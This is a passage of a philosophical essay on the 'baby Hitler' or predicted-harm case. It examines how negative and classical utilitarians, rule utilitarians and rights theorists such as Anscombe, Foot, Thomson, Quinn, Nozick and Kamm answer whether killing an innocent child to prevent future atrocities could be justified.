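A painless death is harmless in itself only if suffering is the one thing that can be bad for a person. Some negative utilitarians hold that people should minimise frustrated preferences. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that, on this view, killing someone who wants to live is bad in itself, even if the victim feels nothing. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, found no satisfactory version of negative utilitarianism based on pain and pleasure, but thought two based on preferences deserved further study.

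Suppose the units now measure frustrated preferences, and an ordinary ten-year-old's wish to go on living is worth 400 of them. Killing the child frustrates that wish and causes the parents 50 units of frustration, 450 in total, while sparing the child leads to 300 units later, so the theory favours sparing the child. But a newborn probably has no wishes about the future. Unless the parents' wish for the baby to live is strong enough to change the result, the comparison is again 50 against 300, and the theory favours killing.

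The change makes no difference to the predicted-harm case. The victims want to live and avoid torture as much as the ten-year-old does, and there are far more of them. Counting preferences can protect a child whose death would prevent only the child's own troubles, but it doesn't protect a child whose death would save many people.

### Häyry's two needs

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, proposes a negative utilitarianism based on two fundamental needs: to avoid suffering and to direct one's own life. In this theory, frustrating one need is as bad as frustrating the other, and anyone who chooses to go on living has a prima facie right to do so, which further considerations can override. Nobody has a duty under the theory to press a "Big Red Button" that would make mankind disappear, because most people have not agreed to it.

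An ordinary ten-year-old clearly has this right. Infants are harder to place, which matters for the baby Hitler case because he is usually imagined as an infant. Häyry leans towards recognising a will to survive in sentient animals, whose instincts usually steer them away from death, but not in fetuses, which neither sustain nor direct themselves. A newborn has feelings and some instincts but cannot survive alone, so it falls between the two.

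In the predicted-harm case, killing the child frustrates the child's needs, while sparing the child frustrates the needs of the victims. When an act would relieve some people's needs at the expense of others', Häyry leaves the case to a wider ethical inquiry that draws on logic, common sense and proportionality, rather than settling it within the theory by adding up the needs.

The theory thus avoids requiring the killing only by leaving the case undecided. Proportionality could still count heavily against the child, given how many people will suffer. Häyry acknowledges that the deferral brings in a side constraint and takes the theory outside standard utilitarianism. The theory also fails to meet the definition of negative utilitarianism that R. N. Smart attacked, because it does not always require the act that leaves the least suffering.

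### Killing and replacing

Many philosophers who pressed the world-destruction argument preferred another form of consequentialism, usually classical utilitarianism. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) argues that this argument gives them no reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, because that theory has parallel implications. Suppose someone could painlessly kill the inhabitants of a paradise without suffering and replace them with others who would have slightly more well-being in total. Classical utilitarianism would require the killing, but negative utilitarianism would not, because there is no suffering to remove. If the paradise contained one brief, mild pain, however, negative utilitarianism would require killing everyone without replacing them.

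The same thing can happen to the ordinary child. Suppose the parents will have another baby only if this child dies, and the second child's life would contain 1,100 units of happiness and 300 of suffering. Killing and replacing the first child yields 1,100 − 300 − 50 = 750, which is more than the 700 from sparing the child. Classical utilitarianism therefore requires killing a harmless child for a gain of 50 units. If these are the only options, negative utilitarianism spares the child, because replacement would raise the suffering from 300 units to 350.

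Knutsson thinks killing to create more happiness is harder to defend than killing to reduce suffering. People often accept killing to prevent something worse, as when someone puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots a man who is about to attack the public. Creating additional happiness does not seem a good enough reason to kill. This makes the killing in the predicted-harm case look better than killing and replacing an ordinary child, and most people would probably agree. But Knutsson's examples do not extend easily to an innocent child, because death spares the animal its own pain and the man is already a threat.

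A classical utilitarian might reply that their theory requires killing in fewer situations. Knutsson answers that this means little until someone explains how to count possible situations. The two theories do differ about an ordinary child, though. Classical utilitarianism requires killing the child only when special facts make the death useful, such as when a happier child would otherwise never exist. Negative utilitarianism requires it whenever the child's life would contain more suffering than the death would cause, which is true of most lives.

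Knutsson also doubts that, in practice, killing everyone is more likely to be the best option for a negative utilitarian than for a classical one. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer, and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. He considers artificial intelligence one of the likelier means of human extinction, but it might also fill space with new sentient beings, some of them in terrible pain. These complications make world destruction a doubtful policy for anyone who wants to reduce suffering, but they do not affect the child's case, where the consequences are fixed in advance.

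The argument compares one form of consequentialism with another and doesn't show that either is acceptable. A deontologist can agree with every step and still reject both theories.

### Ord's criticisms and the reply

Ord is sympathetic to utilitarianism and objects only to giving suffering priority. He imagines a joyful utopia whose people are about to lose almost all their happiness, keeping only the mild pleasures of piped music and potatoes. If nobody would suffer from the change, a strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent it. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that talk of threats and losses leads readers to imagine disappointment, which the example excludes, and that people tend to favour whatever already exists. It proposes starting from an empty world and choosing whether to create blissful people or perfectly untroubled ones, which makes choosing the untroubled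 people look much less callous.

That reply does not carry over to the killing of a child. The child already exists, so the question is whether to end a life rather than begin one. Many people who see no duty to create happy children still think it terrible to kill one.

Ord argues against the view that some suffering is too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh. He imagines a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the last. If no step makes an infinite difference, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness could outweigh it. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that his argument assumes values can be added and multiplied like ordinary numbers, which defenders of that view deny. They can say that no number of pinpricks is as bad as agony without saying that agony is infinitely bad.

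Ord's main objection is that the theory can be worse for everyone. People accept some discomfort for the sake of enjoyment, as when they run for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Even if every person wanted to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness, strict negative utilitarianism would count the exchange as making things worse. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that many of these exchanges actually prevent suffering, such as the embarrassment of arriving late. It also notes that Buddhists and Epicureans have long denied that pleasure can improve on untroubled contentment.

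The case of the ordinary child depends on this dispute. If happiness is good for people, a painless death takes 1,000 units of it from the child, and negative utilitarianism ignores the loss. Knutsson denies that there is any loss. He says he has never noticed having an experience that was better than neutral, and that what people call great moments have mainly brought him relief. On his view, the 1,000 in the table should be zero. Classical utilitarianism would then favour killing the ordinary child too, since living would be worth −300 and dying −50. Most people would say they have had experiences that were better than neutral. Knutsson replies that the disagreement may be about how to classify experiences, and admits that he does not know what more to say.

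Ord also argues that a negative utilitarian must welcome their own mother's death, apart from its effects on others. He says grief is unlikely to change this, because she would die eventually anyway and her family would then grieve almost as much. This argument is weaker for a child. Parents usually die before their children, so killing a child inflicts a grief that most parents would never otherwise feel. That grief could still be smaller than the suffering in a whole life, as it is in the invented figures.

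The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that classical utilitarianism has the same problem with anyone whose future contains more suffering than happiness. It would count a harmless child with 300 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering ahead as better off dead, because dying scores −50 and living scores −700. The Center adds that murder often terrifies its victims, and that a person's usefulness to others can far outweigh the pain in their own life. These are good reasons to expect that a negative utilitarian would oppose nearly all real murders. They don't change what negative utilitarianism implies for the ordinary child, because in that case the death is painless and the child's life does nothing to relieve other people's suffering.

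The last way to defend the reply is to separate the priority of suffering from utilitarianism. Someone can believe that relieving agony matters far more than adding to happiness, and also that people have a right not to be killed. Such a person could refuse to kill either child. But they would no longer be a negative utilitarian, and in the predicted-harm case they would have to explain why one child's right should take priority over preventing 1,000,000 units of suffering.

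## How utilitarians answered cases of killing the innocent (from 1957)

Utilitarians developed most of their replies to the predicted-harm case while answering a different one. In a 1957 article, the Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey described a sheriff who can prevent a riot only by framing an innocent man. Some utilitarians called such examples too far-fetched to matter, while J. J. C. Smart accepted that the sheriff should frame the man. Others appealed to rules, hoping to avoid that conclusion.

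### The sheriff

Smart retold the case in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), which pairs his defence of utilitarianism with a critique by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The sheriff of a small town expects riots that will kill hundreds of people. He can prevent them only by framing and executing an innocent man.

Utilitarians usually reply that somebody might find out that the sheriff framed an innocent man. People would then lose confidence in the law, which could be worse than hundreds of deaths. McCloskey answered by giving the sheriff very good evidence that nobody will find out. Another reply is that the man's death is certain while the riot is only probable, but McCloskey could make the riot certain too. Smart conceded that a critic can always change the story until a utilitarian has to admit that the sheriff must frame the man.

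The four stipulations strengthen the story of the child in the same way. But the child will cause the harm, whereas the scapegoat has nothing to do with the riot. The sheriff also has to deceive the whole town, while someone who kills the child could explain why. Neither difference matters to a utilitarian unless it changes the total benefit or harm.

Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, explains why utilitarians are so vulnerable to these examples. Their main argument against killing is that it has bad side effects, meaning consequences for people other than the victim. The argument fails if there are no side effects, and good side effects become a reason to kill. Saving the child's future victims is an enormously good side effect. Negative utilitarians depend on side effects even more than classical utilitarians do, because they can't also object that killing destroys the victim's future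 happiness.

### Anscombe's charge

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought a decent person would not treat the sheriff's question as open. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she wrote of anyone who really thinks, in advance, that the judicial execution of an innocent person is open to question: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." She gave consequentialism its name in the same paper, and complained that every well-known English moral philosopher since Sidgwick had allowed that killing the innocent might sometimes be right. Jewish and Christian ethics, by contrast, had forbidden certain acts whatever the consequences, including choosing to kill the innocent for any purpose.

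The words "in advance" matter because Anscombe added in a footnote that someone who has this thought in a real emergency is merely "a normally tempted human being". She would presumably judge a philosopher who calmly defends killing baby Hitler more harshly than a time traveller who hesitates when faced with the choice.

She refused to argue because punishing a man for something he is known not to have done is a standard example of injustice, and no expected benefit can make it just. This applies directly to anyone who kills the child as punishment for later crimes. Someone who kills the child only to prevent those crimes isn't punishing anybody, but is still choosing to kill an innocent person.

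Anscombe also attacked Sidgwick's view that people are as responsible for the results they foresee as for those they intend. She imagined a man who supports a child and must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he could no longer support the child. On Sidgwick's view, he must treat going to prison as if it were deliberately withdrawing his support, and may conclude that the disgraceful act is less bad. Anscombe held that people are not responsible for the bad consequences of good actions. By that standard, someone who refuses to kill the future mass murderer foresees the victims' suffering but is not responsible for it. A utilitarian would answer that the victims suffer as much whoever is responsible.

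Anscombe's last complaint was that imaginary cases lead people to decide in imagination to do something bad, which makes them readier to excuse similar acts when the desperate circumstances are absent. When she read the paper aloud, someone proposed the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen-bomb war. Anscombe objected that such examples allow only compliance or open defiance, when the government might instead pretend to comply and arrange for the man to escape. This is good advice for a real government, but the predicted-harm case assumes that there are no milder means, and her reply denies that assumption.

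The American philosopher Jeff McMahan conceded in a book that his theory could in principle justify killing an infant in certain cases, and a reviewer counted him among those with corrupt minds. In *Infanticide* (2007), he replied that some moral convictions are beyond reasonable doubt, but that an absolute ban on infanticide is not one of them, because it fits badly with common beliefs about late abortion. He describes a woman six months pregnant who could save her three-year-old and three other children by aborting the fetus and donating its organs. Most of his students say that she may not. But if he first asks about a woman who has an abortion at the same stage to avoid chronic pain, most of them say that both abortions are permissible.

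That is a reason to examine the conviction rather than treat it as final. The reason is stronger for baby Hitler than for an older child, because McMahan's argument relies on the similarity between newborns and fetuses that could survive outside the womb.

### Are the examples too fanciful?

McCloskey (1965) argued in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* that utilitarianism, if applied consistently, requires unjust punishments that ordinary moral opinion cannot accept. Sprigge (1965) objected in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey* that many of McCloskey's examples were fanciful and so lost much of their force.

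This objection could mean that killing an innocent person is almost never the best option in real life. Knutsson reads Sprigge this way, and the claim is very plausible, because no parent or police officer can reliably predict a baby's future. But it changes the case by making the prediction uncertain. It gives a reason not to kill actual children, but leaves open whether killing the imaginary child would be right.

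The objection could also be that horror at killing children is poor evidence here, because people learned it in a world without reliable prophecies. The stipulations don't answer this version, which gets stronger as the case gets stranger. But it only weakens the evidence against the killing. Someone who distrusts their reaction still needs a reason to think utilitarianism is right about the case.

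Sprigge's defence works better for classical utilitarianism than for negative utilitarianism, which can require painlessly killing an ordinary child, even without a prophecy.

Sprigge added that if utilitarianism never conflicted with what comes naturally to ordinary people, it could not criticise the moralities they already have. Some conflict is therefore to be expected. But a theory with terrible implications would also conflict with common opinion, so the conflict alone is no evidence for utilitarianism.

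### Smart accepts the lesser evil

McCloskey had remarked that, as far as he knew, Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian "happy" to accept the conclusion about the sheriff. Smart protested that he was not happy about it. He hoped such a case would never occur, and said a utilitarian could justify injustice only as the lesser of two evils. But he thought refusing was also hard to accept, since it meant letting hundreds of people die painfully.

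He applied the same reasoning to much larger killings. He held that causing misery and death to tens of millions of people would be right if it were known to be the only way to save hundreds of millions from death and greater misery. He compared this to a battalion commander who sacrifices a patrol to save a company. He thought tyrants who commit atrocities for the sake of a future Utopia are wrong about the facts, because they treat probabilities as certainties and overlook how atrocities brutalise the people who order them and carry them out.

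The commander's case is not very close to the predicted-harm case. His plan may still succeed if the whole patrol comes back alive, whereas the other plan works only by killing the child. Smart would say this makes no difference if the results are equally good, but anyone who needs persuading will probably think it does.

Smart's reply still applies when all four stipulations are granted, because it disputes none of them. The remaining question is whether to trust the principle or the reaction against it. Smart wrote that observations in science are usually more secure than the theories they test, but he saw no similar reason to trust feelings about particular cases more than the general feeling of benevolence behind utilitarianism. He thought particular feelings might be left over from childhood conditioning, though he admitted that approval of the general principle might be too.

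By 1973 Smart was less confident than when he published the first version of his essay in 1961. McCloskey's example had made him somewhat sympathetic to testing principles against cases, and he suspected that no ethical theory could satisfy all of a person's moods. He also expected little from a compromise that weighs justice against well-being, because he could not see how anyone would balance a serious injustice against hundreds of painful deaths.

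He also thought that people would rightly fear a man who could bring himself to frame the scapegoat, because such toughness would be dangerous if he were ever tempted to act selfishly. A utilitarian could therefore prefer to be too squeamish to do this, and to live among other squeamish people. Similarly, someone could believe that killing the child would be right and still hope to be incapable of it. This is close to Anscombe's view of a good person, although she would never have agreed that the killing was right.

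A negative utilitarian can accept the killing in the predicted-harm case on the same grounds as Smart. But they must then also accept painlessly killing ordinary children, where the only "greater evil" prevented is the suffering in a normal life. Few people who agreed with Smart about the sheriff would accept this.

### Hare's two levels of thinking

In *Moral Thinking*, the Oxford philosopher Hare (1981) tried to explain why good people feel so strongly about rules that a utilitarian might have to break. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians, with equal sympathy for everyone affected, and work out which principles to teach and follow. The profile *Richard Hare*, on a website about utilitarianism, gives the rule against stealing as an example of a principle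 for daily life.

Hare contrasted an "archangel", who has unlimited knowledge and no bias and can always think critically, with a "prole", who never can. Real people are somewhere in between. Because they usually face risk and uncertainty, Hare thought they should normally rely on intuitive principles.

The predicted-harm case stipulates that the killer has an archangel's knowledge of what the child will do. This removes ignorance, which is one of the main reasons for sticking to the rule against killing children. At the critical level, Hare therefore has to agree with Smart that the child must be killed. His theory does explain why the killing would still feel monstrous. People who have learned the rule properly cannot set it aside in an exceptional case, and those who could would probably find too many exceptions.

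Knutsson raises two problems for this kind of defence when discussing the killing of everyone on Earth. First, the best dispositions may differ from person to person, so it might be best for a president or a dictator to be prepared to kill in special circumstances. Second, if people should ever calculate consequences directly, they should do so when the stakes are enormous. Both points also apply to killing the child. If reliable prophecies existed, it might be best for the few people who received them to be less squeamish than everyone else.

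Knutsson adds that the defence helps classical and negative utilitarians equally.

### A rule about predicted offenders

Rule utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Hare used rules to guide decisions, but rule utilitarians use them to define which acts are right, so they can say that killing the child would be wrong even if it would have the best results.

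In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), published before McCloskey's sheriff case appeared, the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. He imagined a practice called "telishment", which lets officials arrange the conviction of an innocent person whenever they think it would benefit society. He thought a utilitarian would be very unlikely to justify such a practice, because it would be hard to keep the officials in check.

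A practice that lets officials kill children they expect to become mass murderers would be just as dangerous. Parents would live in fear, officials could kill their enemies' children, and some of the predictions would be wrong. A complete ban would probably have better results. This argument still holds under the four stipulations, because they describe only one child and don't cover what officials would do to others.

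But a rule utilitarian also has to consider a narrower rule, which permits killing a child only when all four stipulations hold. If everyone followed this rule perfectly, it would do better than a complete ban. Accepting it would bring the rule utilitarian back to Smart's conclusion. They could reject it because real people would often persuade themselves that the stipulations held when they did not. In the predicted-harm case, however, the stipulations do hold, so the rule utilitarian would be allowing mass suffering to keep a rule meant to improve people's lives. Smart had called this "rule-worship" in 1956.

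McCloskey objected that an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one. The figures invented earlier show how this could happen. In classical terms, killing the future mass murderer improves the total by 999,250 units, while killing a harmless child reduces it by 750. Leaving fear and abuse aside, a practice that killed 1,300 harmless children for every mass murderer it stopped would do better than a ban. The rule utilitarian's case against the practice therefore depends heavily on fear and abuse.

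For a negative rule utilitarian, it depends entirely on them. On the same figures, the painless death of a harmless child reduces suffering by 250 units, so even the mistakes would count in favour of the practice. Smart agreed with McCloskey that rule utilitarianism offered no escape. Sprigge called it absurd to replace the original theory with rule utilitarianism in order to answer McCloskey.

### Milder means

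The child's future crimes are a reason to kill only if nothing better would prevent them. Suppose we drop the stipulation that no milder means would work, and either placing the child with a foster family or guarding the child for life would certainly prevent the crimes. With fostering, the child's life would contain 300 units of suffering, and the birth parents would suffer 200 units of grief. A life under guard would contain less happiness and more suffering.

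| Choice | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the child | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Place the child with a foster family | 1,000 | 500 | +500 |
| Keep the child under guard for life | 400 | 700 | −300 |

Because all three options save the victims, the options differ only in their effects on the child and the family. Classical utilitarianism therefore requires fostering the child and makes killing wrong, however many people the killing would have saved.

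A gentler method does not always produce a better total. If fostering were impossible, killing the child would be better under classical utilitarianism than a lifetime under guard, because −50 is better than −300. A gentler method also has to be extremely reliable. If fostering had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, it would add 1,000 units of expected suffering from the crimes, and its total would fall from +500 to −500. Killing would then be the better choice under classical utilitarianism, though most people would surely take the risk of fostering for the child's sake.

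Negative utilitarianism favours killing even if fostering is certain to work, because killing involves 50 units of suffering and fostering involves 500. Fostering would be better only if the child grew up to relieve more than 450 units of other people's suffering, or if the killing caused over 500 units of grief and fear. Strict negative utilitarians therefore cannot promise to prefer a milder means whenever one works. A softer version that counts each unit of suffering double can favour fostering, which scores 0 while killing scores −100.

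Waiting is another milder option. An infant is decades away from the crimes, so someone with a reliable prophecy could keep looking for a way to prevent them. Even if the search were hopeless, a classical utilitarian might let the child enjoy some happy years first. Killing the infant is the best option only if the case also stipulates that there will be no later chance to kill. If so, and if nothing else would prevent the crimes, both theories require the killing.

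### Suffering-focused arguments against violence

Writers who give priority to suffering also argue against violence. According to Knutsson, people who want to reduce suffering have strong tactical reasons to compromise and accommodate others' wishes, partly because doing so makes them more likely to achieve their most important goals. He also considers the argument that people pick up subtle signs of one another's dispositions, so someone open to killing would find it harder to get the cooperation that reducing suffering requires. Classical utilitarians can use both arguments too.

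Knutsson also describes a more speculative argument, based on decision theories that count a choice as evidence of what similar people will do elsewhere. Someone who kills for the sake of their own values should think it more likely that similar agents, perhaps in distant parts of a very large universe, are also acting in ways that others disapprove of. One choice changes this estimate only slightly, but there may be enough of these agents for the effect to matter. In the predicted-harm case, the argument could instead favour killing, because if the similar agents face the same choice with the same certainty, a negative utilitarian would want them to kill too.

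The tactical arguments, which appeal to real consequences of violence such as lost trust and cooperation, give negative utilitarians good reason to oppose killing real children. In the predicted-harm case, they can change the verdict only if those losses would cause more suffering than the predicted crimes would, which is very unlikely when the crimes are large enough.

The Center for Reducing Suffering uses the writer Teo Ajantaival's distinction between what a theory implies in principle and what it recommends in practice. It disputes that negative utilitarianism would justify more violence in practice than other consequentialist theories. It also argues that classical utilitarianism has worse implications in principle, because it would approve of any amount of extreme suffering that made enough happy people even happier. This is a serious objection to classical utilitarianism, but it gives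 a negative utilitarian no reason to spare the child.

The Center also cites Mayerfeld and the philosopher Clark Wolf for views that give priority to suffering but also include values that forbid destroying the world. Such a value would protect the child only if it held no matter how much suffering the killing would prevent.

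## Rights as limits on preventing harm (from 1967)

A defender of rights has to explain why killing the child is impermissible without also forbidding every act that leads to one death but saves several lives. Almost everyone thinks some such acts are permissible. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described one involving a runaway tram, and philosophers have used variations on it ever since to work out what a right to life rules out.

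### Killing and letting die

Foot compared a tram driver with a judge. The driver can only steer from a track where five men are working onto a track with one man on it. The judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one man would die instead of five. Yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most are appalled at the idea of framing an innocent man.

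Catholic philosophers explained the difference with the doctrine of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause a death as a foreseen side effect of doing good, but may not cause the same death as a means. The driver doesn't need anyone to die. If the man on the track survives by finding a foothold on the tunnel wall, the driver will not get off and kill him. The judge needs his victim to die, and so, it seems, does anyone who kills the child to stop the crimes.

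Foot once found this explanation convincing but gave it up because of cases like this one. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would be only a side effect, but making the gas would still be wrong.

She proposed that the important difference is between negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, and positive duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge and the hospital would have to injure one person to help others. Even a very strong duty to help does not usually justify that. For example, parents may not commit murder to feed their starving children.

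On this account, killing the child breaks a negative duty to the child to fulfil a positive duty to the future victims. Someone who spares the child lets another person injure those victims but does not injure them. Foot thought that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to stop others from injuring them. Otherwise, a tyrant could oblige us to torture one man by threatening to torture five. The child isn't threatening anyone to get their way, so the worry about blackmail is not a reason to spare them.

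Foot also considered a child whose presence, some years after birth, was certain to cause its mother's death. She thought we would surely not be justified in saving the mother by a process that killed the child. This closely resembles the predicted-harm case, except that only one other person would die. Foot said that what we would be prepared to do for a great many people was "another matter". She also allowed that it may matter if a person's presence is what endangers the others. So she gave a reason against killing the future mass murderer, but did not claim it was decisive.

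### Trolleys and transplants

In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) showed that the difference between killing and letting die could not be the whole explanation. She imagined a surgeon with five patients who will die unless they receive organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up, but he refuses to give up his life. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not cut him up. She then changed the driver's case so that the driver faints and a passer-by must decide whether to throw a switch that turns the trolley onto the one man. Like the surgeon, the passer-by must either kill one person or let five die, yet Thomson thought that he may throw the switch.

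Kamm (2024), another American philosopher, presents cases like these as a challenge for anyone who denies that it is always right to bring about the greater good. They can agree that consequences matter, but they must explain why saving five lives justifies one of these killings and not the other.

Thomson's explanation was that the passer-by meets two conditions. He takes something that already threatens five people and makes it threaten one person instead, and he does this by means that do not in themselves infringe any important right of that person. Turning a trolley onto a side track would not wrong the man there if it missed him. Someone who pushes a fat man off a footbridge to stop the trolley also redirects the danger, but the push infringes the man's rights even if he lands unhurt. The surgeon doesn't redirect anything, because the patients' organ failure never threatens the young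 man.

Killing the child in the predicted-harm case fails both conditions. The killer creates a new danger, such as a knife or a dose of poison, instead of turning an existing one onto the child, and using it directly infringes the child's right to life. Thomson's account therefore does not permit killing the child, although her examples had five people at stake and not a million. She later became stricter, arguing in 2008 that even the passer-by may not turn the trolley, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*.

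### Using a person and removing a danger

Part of what is horrifying about the surgeon is that he uses the young man as a supply of organs. Thomson considered a test on which the surgeon uses the young man only if he could not have saved the patients had the young man ceased to exist just beforehand. The surgeon clearly could not have. But if the child vanished just before the killer struck, the future victims would be safe, so the killer does not use the child.

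Thomson and Foot both thought that using people explains less of the objection to the killing than it seems to. Nobody uses the patient who dies from the hospital's fumes, but killing him is still wrong. Thomson also imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would reach them from the other side if the one man's body didn't stop it. Turning the trolley then saves the five only because the man is there, but she thought it was still permissible for a passer-by to turn it.

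The American philosopher Warren Quinn gave the idea of using people a larger role. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) revised the doctrine of double effect so that it applies whenever a person deliberately involves victims in a plan, achieves the aim by involving them, and harms them as a result. He called this direct agency, and thought it needs a stronger justification than causing equal harm as a side effect. He divided it into two kinds. Opportunistic agents, like the surgeon, benefit from the victim's presence. Eliminative agents remove an obstacle or danger that the victim presents, which Quinn thought was easier to justify.

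Killing the child is eliminative. It is also direct, even if the killer denies wanting the child dead. The killer strictly needs only to prevent the child from ever giving the orders, which a permanent coma would also do. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses a similar excuse for a pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender and who could say that he needs them only to appear dead until the war is over. Foot had already mocked such reasoning by imagining trapped explorers who dynamite a fat man out of the mouth of a cave and say that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces. Quinn's definition excludes the excuse because it requires only that the killer deliberately does something to the child that turns out to be harmful.

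Quinn's definition of direct agency fits the killing of the child better than his reason for objecting to it does. He thought it offensive that such agents presume the victim is available for their purposes. The surgeon presumes this about the young man's organs. But the child's killer has no use for the child, and would have been glad if the child had never been born.

As McMahan explains, Quinn held that a bad intention makes an act worse only if the act would violate a right anyway. Even if the killer does not use the child as a means, the killing still violates the child's right to life, which is the child's most important protection. Reibetanz (1998) adds in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* that people can do permissible things for the same reasons that Quinn found objectionable, which is another reason not to rest the case on the killer's attitude.

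McMahan thinks Quinn gave intentions too little weight. He imagines a man who sends his wealthy uncle out in a storm to close the car windows, hoping for the one-in-a-million chance that lightning will kill him. Asking someone to close a window violates no right, but it becomes wrong when done with that hope. If McMahan is correct, it would also be wrong to send the future mass murderer on errands in thunderstorms in the hope that lightning will kill him.

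Some philosophers justify killing innocent people in self-defence on the grounds that it eliminates a danger. Jonathan Quong holds that a person who kills a bystander to survive uses the bystander as a tool, whereas a person who kills an innocent threat only eliminates the threat. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) replies that this difference is not enough to explain why killing the threat is permissible. Even if Quong is right, his view does not obviously cover the child. He permits people to put their own survival first, but a time traveller would usually be saving strangers, and an infant in a cot is not yet a threat to anyone.

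The traditional doctrine was even stricter about pre-emptive killing. A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that it is permissible to fight off an attacker but not to kill someone who is known to be plotting an attack. If the doctrine forbids killing a plotter, it must also forbid killing an infant who has plotted nothing.

### Side constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of why preventing many rights violations does not justify committing one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he distinguished treating rights as goals, which leads to what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", from treating them as side constraints. Side constraints limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing rights violations.

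If the child will grow up to murder a million people, a utilitarian of rights must kill the child. Someone who accepts a side constraint against killing innocent people must not, no matter how many people the child will kill.

Lecture notes from Pomona College apply Nozick's view to the sheriff who can stop a riot by executing an innocent man. On this view, the sheriff may not execute him. He may save the other people by permissible means but isn't required to, so his duties don't conflict. By the same reasoning, a person who knows what the child will do faces no dilemma. This answer is consistent, but only because it denies any duty to rescue a million people. Foot's view is more plausible. She thought we also have a very strict duty to prevent others from inflicting injury, though it is less strict than the duty not to inflict injury ourselves.

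Nozick wanted to base the constraints on a feature of people themselves. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to his work, emphasises the capacity to shape one's life by an overall plan, which he thought gives a life its meaning. Killing someone for other people's benefit destroys that capacity. A ten-year-old has it to some extent, but an infant does not yet, so this basis is weakest in the baby Hitler case. A defender of Nozick could reply that the infant will develop the capacity. But if the infant's future counts in favour of protecting him, it is harder to explain why the crimes in that future do not count against protecting him.

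Nozick also declined to say whether side constraints are absolute. In a footnote, he raised the question at issue in the predicted-harm case, whether people may violate these constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question.

### How can it be wrong to minimise wrongs?

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler found constraints puzzling even when no catastrophe was involved. If murder is so terrible, it seems reasonable to want as few murders as possible, so it is hard to see why it would be wrong to commit one murder that prevents five others. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology.

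One answer is that people are specially responsible for their own actions, so a person should not murder even if others then commit more murders. But most deontologists also forbid killing one person to reduce the number of one's own murders. Thomson imagined that the surgeon's five patients need organs because he poisoned them to inherit their money. He now regrets it, and if they die he will have murdered five people. He still may not cut up the young man, even though he would then have killed one person instead of five.

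Thomson's own answer was that comparing acts does not settle what a particular person may do. Killing five people is worse than killing one, but when a villain will kill five unless someone else kills one, that other person's options are to kill one or to let the villain kill five. Similarly, the child's future crimes will be far worse than killing the child would be, but committing them is not one of the would-be killer's options. This removes any contradiction in the constraint, but it doesn't explain why the constraint should exist, which is what Scheffler was asking.

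In *Morality, Mortality* (1996), Kamm explained such limits in terms of moral status. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five murders, everyone would be someone whom others may kill for that purpose. If it is not permissible, everyone is more inviolable, including the five victims, because their murderers wrong them even when nobody steps in. A person's status depends on what others may do to them, not on what actually happens to them. Minimising murders would therefore protect more people's lives but make everyone less inviolable.

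Shelly Kagan, a critic of constraints, objected that people could also have the status of being important enough to save. A ban on killing one person to save five raises everyone's inviolability but lowers their "saveability", and Kamm needs a reason to care more about inviolability. One can also doubt whether an argument of this sort proves anything, since it might be good for people to be inviolable without its being true that they are.

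Kamm's argument faces a difficulty in the predicted-harm case that it does not face in the surgeon case. Anyone might have the right blood type, so permission to take organs would lower everyone's status. But permission to kill future mass murderers would directly expose only those few people to being killed. Kamm's defenders can answer that people are inviolable because they are people, and that a child who has done nothing cannot be less inviolable than others. They would be assuming that future crimes do not affect the child's rights, which some philosophers later disputed.

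### Setiya, Chappell and the four outcomes

Scheffler's puzzle can also be stated as a question about what people should want to happen. In a doctoral thesis on constraints, Bruns (2021) separates interpretations of the puzzle based on preferences, goals, concern and value. The sharpest recent argument is about the preference version.

Philosophers usually assumed that a constraint against killing gives each person the aim of not killing anyone themselves, while bystanders could hope for whichever outcome has the fewest killings. Kieran Setiya denied this in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018). As *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) summarises an early version of his argument, if it is wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings, then everyone should prefer that nobody does it. On this view, a stranger who learns that a time traveller is about to kill the child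 in the cot should hope that the time traveller doesn't do it.

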